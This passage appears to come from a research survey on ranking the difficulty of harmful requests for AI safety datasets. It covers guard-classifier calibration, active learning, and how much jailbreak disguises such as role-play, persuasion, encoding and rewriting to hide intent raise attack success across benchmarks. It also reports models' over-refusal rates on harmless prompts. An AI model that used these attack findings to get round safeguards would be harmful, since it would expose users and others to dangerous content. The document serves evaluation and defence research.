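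### Newer classifiers that train on their own mistakes

Several recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the verdict can change from one attempt to the next. Their developers measure uncertainty by sampling several verdicts for each training item and counting how many match its label. This resembles a failure rate, except that the mistakes are the classifier's rather than a chatbot's.

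*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines a hard item as one that draws both correct and incorrect verdicts from the model. It adds items that are hard for other versions of the model, trained on different subsets of the data, then applies DPO to pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. Items with more errors get more weight, with weights between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, where γ is below 1.

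Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, sampled four verdicts from a model for each item in WildGuardMix. The model got 85% of the items right all four times. The researchers treated items with two or three correct verdicts as difficult, added a second copy of each to the training set and trained again. Performance rose by only 0.5%, and reinforcement learning on the difficult items lowered the overall score. There was probably little left to gain, since a model trained on 5,000 random items already matched one trained on the full set.

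Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, sample three verdicts and also use the items that the model always gets wrong.

| Study | Always right | Sometimes right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GuardReasoner* | Left out of the second stage | Used for preference training | Left out of the second stage |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Not repeated | Repeated if right two or three times in four | Not repeated |
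| *DT-Guard* | Skipped | Used for preference training | Repeated in supervised training |

The DT-Guard paper had also used split verdicts to prepare its labels. When the language model GLM-5.1 disagreed with a dataset's original label, it labelled the item three more times, and the paper marked any split result as "borderline". The paper treated a 2–1 split from GLM-5.1 as a sign that the item was ambiguous, but treated the same split from DT-Guard as a sign that the model lacked training. Three verdicts from one model can't show which interpretation is right.

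Other developers generate uncertain cases instead of searching for them. *BARRED* (2026) has a language model write examples close to the boundary of a custom policy, and other models then debate whether the labels are correct.

### Is 80% confidence right 80% of the time?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80 of every 100 verdicts given with 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort verdicts into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

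ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a classifier gives 90% of its verdicts with 95% confidence but is right on 85% of those, and is perfectly calibrated on the rest, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 10% = 9%.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. It measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Calibration also varied by dataset, and WildGuard's ECE on requests ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%.

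On requests disguised by jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 34.9%. Most of that gap must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, because overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, which is at most about 13% at that F1. An uncertainty score would therefore mark many of these requests as hard even though WildGuard classified them correctly.

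The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, T, chosen on labelled data. With T = 3, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.79. Hu (2026) found in *Safety-Flag* that this cut the ECE of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. In the earlier study by Liu, Huang and colleagues, it lowered WildGuard's average ECE for requests only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Hu chose T on half of the pooled items and tested on the other half, while Liu, Huang and colleagues chose it on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The studies also used different models, but the contrast suggests that a correction fitted to one kind of request may not work for another.

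Temperature scaling never changes which requests a classifier is least certain about, so it can't improve a difficulty ranking. It can change which prompts are selected by a fixed cutoff, such as keeping every prompt between 35% and 65%, and the result of averaging several classifiers' probabilities.

Ranking requests by a classifier's uncertainty is useful only if its mistakes are concentrated among the uncertain items. Hu tested this on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets by setting aside the half that each model was least confident about.

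| Model | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Reviewing the uncertain half would miss about a quarter of Gemma's mistakes and nearly two fifths of OLMo's, even though OLMo is better calibrated.

Some classifiers' probabilities are almost useless for ranking requests. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models for text and images. The model that gives only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. The model that writes out its reasoning first gave probabilities at 0 or 1 99.8% of the time. Its reasoning probably settles the verdict before the model states it, which is a good reason to sample several verdicts instead of reading one probability.

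A different classifier design may help. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) hide some of a request's words and measure how well a model predicts them when told the request is safe and when told it is unsafe. They use the difference to calculate the probability of harm. Because the score depends on words throughout the request, a single alarming phrase such as "credit card details" has less influence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional guard model. The new model also made fewer mistakes with over 90% confidence, the kind that uncertainty sampling is least likely to find.

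### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar harms

Researchers call confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of an image classifier trained on light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs. The classifier labels light-furred dogs as cats with high confidence, because nothing in its training showed that fur colour was irrelevant. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) concludes that active learning cannot find such mistakes.

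The same can happen with harmful requests. Suppose a user asks how to pressure a confused grandparent into changing a will, and the classifier's training data contain no examples of elder abuse. The request has no violent or sexual words and resembles ordinary questions about inheritance, so the classifier might give it a probability of 0.02. Its entropy is 0.14 bits, far below the 0.72 bits for the Wi-Fi question. Uncertainty sampling would rank it among the easiest requests and leave it unlabelled, so the next version of the classifier would have the same gap. Adding more classifiers trained on the same data probably wouldn't help, because they would lack the same examples.

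There is less direct evidence from safety classifiers. ShieldGemma, a guard model whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's test, including most of those from BeaverTails. Hu's miss rates don't show which mistakes were confident and which were close calls, but other guard models are overconfident, which suggests that many of ShieldGemma's misses were confident.

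OpenAI also found limits to starting from existing data. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 on self-harm in real traffic, on a scale where 1 means it ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. Some subcategories still had very few harmful examples after several rounds of active learning, so the team used a language model to write more.

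Confident mistakes are easier to find in data that people have labelled. If the request about the will has a "harmful" label, its loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.9, compared with 0.22 for the Wi-Fi question. But wrong labels also produce high losses. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) drops the 20% of examples with the highest loss as likely outliers, then keeps the remaining examples with above-average loss. That rule could easily discard the request about the will. The supervised stage in *DT-Guard* would keep it, along with any wrong labels that the team's checks missed.

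### Adding random and varied requests

The standard remedy is to choose some of the items without regard to uncertainty. Random selection gives every request a chance of being labeled, but it finds rare harms slowly. OpenAI found hateful threats in 0.017% of sampled prompts. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has a 29% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance requires about 17,600 prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of general text annotation, describes a strategy that picks 10% of items at random and the rest by predicted error. If 2,000 prompts were chosen this way, the 200 random ones would have a 3% chance of including a hateful threat.

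*On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) selects every item at random, giving uncertain items a higher probability without excluding the others. It proves that, with enough draws, this method will very probably select at least one item from any group that the classifier confidently gets wrong and that makes up a given share of the data. One example may not be enough to correct the classifier, but it can alert the developer to look for more.

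Diversity sampling groups similar requests and selects some from every group. It works well if an unfamiliar harm forms a group of its own, but the request about the will might be grouped with thousands of innocent questions about inheritance. OpenAI did not try this method because of the computation it required, but it did weight its selected samples by the square root of how common their type was, so a type 100 times as common as another got only ten times the weight. *UniGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to difficulty. A language model rates each case for clarity and difficulty, and the developers sample 1,000 cases across the whole range so that clear cases stay in the training set.

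Developers can also search for confident mistakes directly. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* divides the data into groups, has people check some confident predictions in each, and concentrates on the groups where they find mistakes. *ProGuard* (2025) instead trains a guard model to describe types of harm missing from its list of categories.

OpenAI's results are good evidence that a mixed strategy finds more examples of known harms. They can't show how well it finds unfamiliar ones, because the team counted only harms in the eight categories it had already defined.

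## Does a more elaborate attack make a request harder?

Unlike failure rates, losses, votes and classifier scores, attack sophistication takes almost no work to measure, because the people who write the dataset decide it in advance. They can label the plain question about the neighbor's Wi-Fi "easy" and a disguised version of it "hard" without running a model.

Most disguises, or jailbreaks, belong to a few broad types. Some add a story, a role or a false reason for asking. Others use persuasion, milder wording, translation or encoding. An attacker may also tell the model to ignore its rules, or split the request across several messages so that no single one shows the whole aim.

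Calling the disguised version of a request hard means predicting that models will fail on it more often than on the plain version. Researchers can check this by comparing responses to the two versions, but most available tests use single messages and provide little evidence about longer conversations.

### Three datasets with plain and disguised requests

*WildJailbreak*, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced, has four parts.

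| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless | 50,050 | 78,706 |

The dataset's builders collected tactics that real users had tried on chatbots and grouped them into about 5,700 types. Language models then rewrote the plain harmful requests, using two to seven tactics for each. The disguised harmless prompts have the same style but ask for nothing harmful. A model trained on only the harmful parts refused 54.4% of disguised harmless test prompts, while a model trained on all four parts refused 1.6%.

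Training on disguised requests only partly prepared a model for plain ones, which suggests that disguised requests are not simply harder versions of plain ones. The table shows how often versions of a small Llama 2 model gave harmful responses.

| Safety data used in training | Plain requests (HarmBench) | Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| Plain parts only | 1.9% | 57.5% |
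| Disguised parts only | 20.8% | 2.5% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% |

The model trained on "hard" requests failed on "easy" requests about eleven times as often as the model trained on them. Part of that gap may arise because HarmBench is a separate dataset, while the disguised test prompts came from the same source as the training data.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) chose the hard requests in *SALAD-Bench* partly by measuring how models responded. They started with about 21,000 plain questions and picked about 4,000 that models did not usually refuse. They then applied several attack methods to these, producing about 240,000 disguised questions. They tested all of these on the models and kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe responses.

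The scores are now old, but the drops were large. GPT-4 responded safely to 93.5% of the plain questions and 80.3% of the disguised ones, and Gemini Pro's score fell from 88.3% to 20.0%. The disguises don't explain all of the drop, because Li and colleagues had selected questions that models were already inclined to answer and then kept only the most successful attacks. They also seem to have selected the questions using the same models they later scored, which would itself lower the scores. They discarded another 235,000 disguised questions, which would have counted as equally hard if the label depended only on how a question was constructed.

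Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) varied one feature at a time in *SORRY-Bench*. They wrote 440 harmful requests as instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, then rewrote each request in 20 ways, which added 8,800 more. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, for three of the eight models they tested on these variations.

| Version of the request | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
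|---|---|---|---|
| Original (compliance rate) | 30% | 22% | 67% |
| Phrased as a question | +2 | +2 | −13 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +16 |
| Persuasion (five kinds) | +52 to +65 | +23 to +38 | +5 to +22 |
| Encoding (four kinds) | −30 to +16 | −22 to −20 | −67 to −65 |
| Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi | −4 to +1 | +27 to +38 | −58 to −28 |

Encoding, which looks like the most elaborate disguise to a human reader, cut compliance to almost nothing for seven of the eight models. Most of them could not read the encoded requests and often produced nonsense, which Xie and colleagues counted as refusal. GPT-4o understood more and complied more often under two of the four encodings. Translation into less common languages raised compliance for some models and lowered it for others, probably because those models barely knew the languages. These models are also out of date, but the pattern shows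 why one ranking of disguises can't hold for every model.

### The same requests with and without a disguise

Maple, Yucel and colleagues ran a newer test for the industry consortium MLCommons, reported in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). They gave eight open models 264 plain requests from 11 harm categories, then the same requests under 11 known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, so the attacks made requests harder on average.

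The average combines different results for smaller and larger models. The three smaller models gave unsafe responses about 21 percentage points more often under attack. Given the overall result, this implies that the five larger models hardly changed on average. Three of them, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. The team had also used one of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to choose the most effective settings for each attack, which may have inflated that model's increase.

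The type of disguise also mattered. Role-play and ready-made templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and requests placed inside a structured format 32.8%. Encoding, instructions to override the rules, and small alterations to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. Disguises narrowed the differences between harm categories. The rate for violent crime, which was the lowest for plain requests, rose from 1.6% to 16.7%, while the rate for sexual content, which was the highest, fell from 20.3% to 17.7%.

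Judging errors make the exact rates uncertain. On responses that people had labelled, the automated judge marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and reportedly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The 37.9% rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge flagged fewer than 19% of all responses in it. The labelled sample may have been unusually difficult to judge. Maple and colleagues warn that disguised requests draw odd responses that are harder to judge, so errors may not cancel out when comparing plain and disguised results.

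Researchers sometimes accept the label without such a check. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes disguised harmful requests as the most challenging condition for a model, and its results fit that description for four of five models. For example, the moderation filter flagged Qwen3-14B's responses to 8.3% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests and 2.0% of HarmBench's plain ones. The order was reversed for GPT-OSS-20B, with flagged responses to 17 of 2,000 disguised requests (0.9%) and 16 of 400 plain ones (4.0%). These numbers can't isolate the effect of the disguise, because the two sets ask for different things and the filter can flag a refusal that repeats harmful text. Still, a tester who used only the "hard" set would have missed GPT-OSS-20B's higher rate of flagged responses on the plain requests.

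A fair comparison also gives the plain and disguised versions of a request the same number of attempts. If a tester tries the plain version once and the disguised version 20 times, some of the difference in success comes from the 19 extra attempts. Li and colleagues tried human-written jailbreak templates against Llama-2-7B on a set of 200 resistant questions. At least one template succeeded on 89.5% of the questions, but the average template succeeded on only 11%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even plain requests, repeated unchanged, had an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a model judged the answers.

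### Anthropic's harder test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an experiment to find prompts that would again distinguish between recent models, which had reached near-perfect scores on the company's ordinary single-message tests. Anthropic generated 140,000 prompts, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless ones for each of 14 policy areas. It then rewrote the harmful ones to make their intent less explicit and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting.

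Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18% of the harder harmful prompts and 99.64% of the baseline harmful prompts. This small drop may come from the languages used, because the baseline set covers seven languages and the harder set is only in English. On the English prompts in the baseline set, Opus 4.6 scored 99.11%. The next table therefore uses English results for both sets.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts: baseline | Harder | Refusals of harmless prompts: baseline | Harder |
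|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

No model lost more than 0.4 percentage points on the harmful prompts, so making the intent less explicit hardly made them harder. The comparison is imperfect because the baseline prompts were handwritten and included an extra category, high-yield explosives. But these differences would be unlikely to hide a large increase in difficulty from the rewriting in all four models.

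One of Anthropic's published examples suggests why the rewriting had so little effect. The original request, about human trafficking, states its purpose outright. The rewritten version leaves the purpose out, but the remaining details still make it fairly obvious. The second version might seem subtler to a person, but a model that processes the whole message can still detect its purpose.

The models did differ in how often they refused the harder harmless prompts, and their ranking reversed. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had refused the fewest ordinary harmless prompts, refused the most of the harder ones. Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.69% of them in its default mode and 5.32% when it reasoned at length before answering.

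Anthropic labelled both halves "higher-difficulty" before testing them. The label proved wrong for the harmful half and right for the harmless half on three of the four models. It reflects what the builder did to a prompt, and only the responses show whether that made the prompt harder. Gupta and colleagues' results support this, since more than half of their 5,000 disguised requests never succeeded in 64 attempts.

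Researchers could still find a hard set within Anthropic's prompts by measuring which ones a model fails on. At a failure rate of 0.82%, Opus 4.6 would give about 570 harmful responses in one pass through the 70,000 harmful prompts. Some of those would be chance failures or judging errors, but repeated sampling could identify the prompts on which the model fails regularly, probably less than 1% of the 70,000.

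### Another study found the opposite

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, also made harmful requests less explicit, but got very different results. They argue that popular test sets are full of words that openly signal harm, which real attackers would avoid. They had a language model rewrite each request once without those signals, then tested both versions on ten models. Rewriting raised the average attack success rate from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

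Newer models may explain some of the contrast with Anthropic's result. Golchin and Wetter tested only two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and neither is in Anthropic's comparison. Their rewriting was probably also more thorough, since they aimed to remove every obvious signal, while Anthropic's example kept several.

The scoring may matter as much. Golchin and Wetter counted an attack as successful if the response contained practical information that would serve the *original* harmful purpose. This is a sensible way to check that a rewrite still asks for the same thing, but a response can serve a harmful purpose and still be an acceptable answer to the words the model saw. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses, so any error about which details preserved the harm could have affected both steps.

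A success rate doesn't show whether the rewritten requests are still harmful. If they remain clearly harmful to a careful reader, the study has found a serious weakness in these models, but if many have become questions that a model should answer, it has mostly found that the same information can have both harmful and harmless uses. To find out, people would need to read the rewritten requests without seeing the originals and decide which ones a model ought to refuse.

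### When rewriting changes the request

A disguise can affect three things at once: whether the request still asks for something harmful, whether the model understands it, and whether the model complies. A simple model of the harmful response rate is

harmful response rate = k × u × c

Here k is the share of rewritten requests that keep their harmful aim, and u is the chance that the model understands such a request. Only c, the chance that the model complies once it has understood, reflects its resistance.

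Suppose a model understands every plain request and complies with 10% of them. Disguising the requests raises compliance to 30%, but only 80% of the disguised requests keep their original aim, and the model understands only 40% of those.

| | k | u | c | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10.0% |
| Disguised request | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 9.6% |
| Disguised request, more capable model | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 22.8% |

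The disguise tripled the model's willingness to comply, but the first two rates do not show this effect. In the last row, a more capable model is equally willing but understands more requests, so its harmful response rate more than doubles. A disguise that looks easy today may therefore become hard as models improve. This is most likely with encoded requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these may have low success rates because models fail to understand them, not because models refuse.

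The results don't show why the three large models were safer under attack. The models may have misunderstood the disguised requests, recognised the attacks and refused, or given harmful responses in a form the judge could not read. A tester could check whether a model understands a disguise by applying it to harmless requests. If the model answers those correctly, its safe response to a harmful request in the same disguise is stronger evidence that it resisted the attack. WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts could be used to check this for story and role-play disguises.

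Dataset builders can also try to keep k close to 1. The WildJailbreak team used one filter to remove off-topic rewrites and another to remove low-risk ones. In a test on the small model Vicuna-7B, the filters cut the average number of attempts needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46. If the removed rewrites would never have succeeded, about a third of the unfiltered ones were unusable. Without the filters, many of the model's responses would have been safe only because the request was no longer harmful.

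Judges need to see the original request too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds only if the response is at least as harmful as a response to the original request. This rule keeps a weakened request from counting as a successful attack, but the safe response still counts as a failed attack, which makes the model look resistant. Testers also have to remove weakened requests from the total.

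### "Challenging" for the attacker

*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how rewording can remove a request's harmful aim. A popular test set includes a request for a program that automates hate speech on social media. Deleting the word "hate" leaves an ordinary programming request, which ChatGPT answered in detail. The answer would help somebody who wanted to spread hate speech, but no developer's policy would forbid it. An attack that rewords requests can therefore look very effective on a test set full of such cases.

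ClearHarm, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tries to avoid the problem. Its 179 prompts concern biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, and the builders asked for requests that are useful only for causing harm. The idea is that rewording such a request can't make it acceptable if it still asks for the same information. Hollinsworth and colleagues found it harder to get harmful responses with these prompts than with three existing test sets, including SORRY-Bench, and call ClearHarm "a more challenging jailbreak dataset".

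ClearHarm's plainly worded requests are challenging for the attacker because a model can easily recognise them. Gupta and colleagues' 8B Llama model rarely failed on them even before extra training. A dataset builder who added ClearHarm to a pool of hard training examples because it is described as "challenging" would mostly be adding requests that the model already refuses.

SALAD-Bench gives similar names to two sets of questions that are hard in different ways. Its 5,000 "attack-enhanced" questions are hard for the model, since they are the ones models failed on most often. The 200 "defense-enhanced" questions are hard for the attacker. Models usually refused them, few attack methods could get them answered, and they include added protective instructions. Grouping both sets as "enhanced" would mix requests from opposite ends of the failure-rate scale.

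ClearHarm can be very useful in a test even if it is hard for attackers, because when a model answers a disguised ClearHarm request with detailed instructions, the tester has much less reason to suspect that the rewriting made the request innocent. Applying Golchin and Wetter's rewrites to ClearHarm's 179 prompts would help show how much of their 87.5% success rate comes from weak safeguards and how much from requests that have acceptable versions.

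## Do the measures pick out the same requests?

Suppose a dataset contains six harmful requests, A to F, and its builder ranks them in three ways, from 1 (easiest) to 6 (hardest). The attack tier grades how elaborately a request disguises its aim. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Request | Failure rate | Attack tier | Annotator entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
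| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Hardest three** | D, E, F | C, E, F | A, D, F |

Request A might be a fairly plain question about tracking a spouse's phone. Models refuse it, but annotators disagree about whether it is harmful. Request E might be a role-play that asks for a bomb recipe. Every annotator calls it harmful, but models often answer it.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are:

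ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a request's two ranks and n is the number of requests. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Failure rate and attack tier differ by one rank on every request, so the squared differences sum to 6 and the correlation is 0.83. For failure rate and entropy, the squared differences sum to 48 and the correlation is −0.37.

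Even so, the three hardest requests by failure rate share two requests with each of the other lists. A correlation depends on the whole ranking, while a builder who keeps only the hardest requests uses only the top. Six requests are too few to prove much, since two random lists of three would share 1.5 requests on average. In a large dataset, correlation and overlap are more closely related. The next table shows the expected overlap if both scores follow a bell curve.

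| Correlation | Shared requests in the hardest half | Shared requests in the hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 69% |

Most published correlations between human and model difficulty are below 0.45. At that level, if one dataset builder kept the hardest tenth of requests by human difficulty and another kept the hardest tenth by model difficulty, they would keep mostly different requests.

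### Human disagreement and model difficulty

The comparison closest to safety comes from content moderation, though it uses social media posts rather than requests to a chatbot. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on three collections of posts that people had labelled for offensiveness or hate speech. For each post, they recorded the classifier's confidence in the correct label, averaged over training, and the share of annotators who chose the majority label. The two measures had correlations of 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45 in the three collections, so posts that divided annotators also tended to be harder for the classifiers to learn.

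Anand and colleagues then trained a second kind of model to predict each annotator's label. On posts where the first classifier's confidence was below 50%, the second was more confident about minority votes than about majority votes. Some posts had apparently looked hard because the majority label left out a pattern in the minority's votes.

*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) makes a broader comparison, with 11 model-based measures and 29 models. Its main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is not a safety task. The test items come from the SNLI and MNLI datasets, and about 100 people labelled each one, so the human scores are unusually precise. The table shows the range of rank correlations between the measures and human disagreement.

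| Model-based measure | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the correct label, such as uncertainty | 0.18 to 0.39 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Uses the correct label, such as the share of models that fail | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.07 to 0.25 |

Measures of the same kind agreed much better. The two human measures had a correlation of about 0.9, as did any two measures that used the correct label. Measures that ignored the correct label varied more among themselves.

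Uncertainty measures did worse partly because they rank confident mistakes as easy, as a safety classifier's uncertainty does.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, report better agreement, mostly between models. Their score measures how much an item's text helps a model predict the item's label:

score = log₂(probability of the correct label with the text) − log₂(probability without it)

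If a model gives the correct label a 50% chance without the text and 90% with it, the score is 0.85 bits. If the text lowers the chance to 10%, the score is −2.3 bits and the item counts as very hard. Scores from four models have been compared on two tasks, neither of them about safety. The correlations between models were above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

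Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that items with more annotator agreement had higher scores on average. This is compatible with the low correlations reported by Mickus and colleagues, because an average can rise clearly even when individual items vary widely around it.

*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) studied crowd workers who marked descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes in summaries of clinical trials. It counted a sentence as difficult if the workers' markings differed from a reference. Workers can all make the same mistake, so difficulty in this sense is not the same as disagreement among them. The correlations between difficulty and agreement were 0.34, 0.30 and 0.31 for the three kinds of description. This isn't a safety task either, but the two measures could differ in the same way if untrained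 annotators all missed a coded threat.

Training results can't replace these comparisons, because two scores can improve training equally without selecting the same items. In *HuCurl* (2023), Elgaar and Amiri used annotator entropy and training loss separately to sort the same general-language datasets into easy, medium and hard groups. After they tuned the training schedule for each score, average accuracy was 78.4% with entropy and 78.3% with loss. They did not report how much the groups overlapped.

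### Reward margins and surface features

In Zhang and colleagues' two datasets of mostly ordinary requests, a small reward margin from a standard reward model was no better than chance at identifying disputed preference pairs, and sometimes worse. The reward margin is the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. Disputed pairs had a smaller margin than undisputed ones in 40% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model, where chance is 50%.

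This may be partly because pairs that annotators agree are ties also have small margins. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of annotators' ratings, and these did better, at 58% to 65%. The responses therefore contained some information about disagreement that a single margin did not capture.

Explicit and implicit margins can also conflict, so *Less is More* (2025) recommends giving a pair low priority if either margin is small.

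Attack tiers differ from the other measures because a builder can assign them from the text alone. The closest general test of text-based measures is in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026), which scored 3,647 SNLI items on text features such as length, rare words, sentence structure and how predictable the wording was. All the features together explained less than 5% of the variation in annotator entropy and less than 10% of the variation in any measure of how hard the items were for models to learn. But annotator entropy and the model measures did align with each other.

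This was not a safety task, and it provides little evidence about jailbreaks. Attackers choose a disguise because they expect it to work on a model, whereas nobody makes a sentence longer for that reason. Still, the result is a good reason not to substitute length or complexity for attack tier.

### Comparisons on harmful requests

We found no study that computes several of the five difficulty measures on the same harmful requests, but two safety studies cover parts of the question.

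Mishra and colleagues tested how well five safety classifiers could predict harmful responses from the request alone. They scored each classifier by its average precision. A random ranking of their test data would score about 0.04. Without further training, the classifiers scored between 0.04 and 0.30. After training on labelled responses, four of the five scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the request alone, and 0.65 to 0.71 when also given the response. A request's wording therefore carries some information about whether models will fail on it, but most of the classifiers hardly used that information before the further training. The classifiers' scores predict harm rather than measure uncertainty, so these results don't show whether uncertain requests are the ones that models fail on.

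Even one measure can pick out different requests when the evaluator changes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses to attacks on two Llama models. All eight classed 918 responses as failed attacks and 10 as successes. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that people had labelled as successes.

One evaluator, OpenAI's moderation filter, counted 58 responses as successes, a rate of 5.6%. Human labelers counted 48, a rate of 4.6%. Only 13 responses were on both lists, so comparing the rates alone would make the filter and the people seem to agree much more than they did.

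### When agreement is misleading

Two measures can agree because of how they are calculated. Learned step and validation loss share a formula, and minority share and entropy summarise the same votes.

Scores from the same model can also agree because of chance events in its training. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained an image classifier 40 times on a standard set of small photographs and computed several difficulty scores in each run. When two scores were closely related, one score's values from a single run matched the other's values from that run better than they matched the other's average over all runs. Some of the agreement within a run therefore came from chance and would disappear in the next run.

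Shared label errors have a similar effect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines ten supposedly harmful prompts about adult content from a jailbreak study. Complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If an acceptable prompt keeps its "harmful" label, models will seem to fail on it often, annotators may dispute the label, and a well-trained classifier will have a high loss on it. The prompt would then count as hard on three measures because of one labeling error.

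A few such mistakes can make otherwise unrelated scores correlate. Suppose two scores are uncorrelated on correctly labelled requests, but a tenth of the requests are mislabelled and score two standard deviations higher on both. The correlation across the whole dataset is then 0.26, not far below the figures from the medical study.

Models can also rely on the same shortcut. In a hate speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words carried about two thirds of the information that a classifier could use to predict the labels. A hateful post without those words would probably be hard for every classifier that relies on them, even if a person would recognise it at once.

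### When disagreement is misleading

Noise has the opposite effect. The reliability of a score is the correlation between two independent measurements of it, such as failure rates from two separate batches of responses. If the noise in two scores is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

For example, if the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.36.

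Common ways of scoring harmful requests can be noisier than that. Gupta and colleagues measured failure rates on 5,000 requests, and the spread of those rates implies a reliability of about 0.98 with 64 responses per request, but only about 0.4 with a single response. These figures account for sampling noise but not judging errors.

Votes from three annotators may be noisier still. If 10% of all potential raters dissent on half of the requests, and raters are evenly divided on the other half, a panel of three will split on 27% of the first group and 75% of the second. This gives the votes a reliability of about 0.23. The correlation between these votes and failures on a single response would be about 0.3 even if the underlying quantities matched perfectly. Increasing the number of responses to 64 would raise it only to about 0.47, because the votes would still be noisy.

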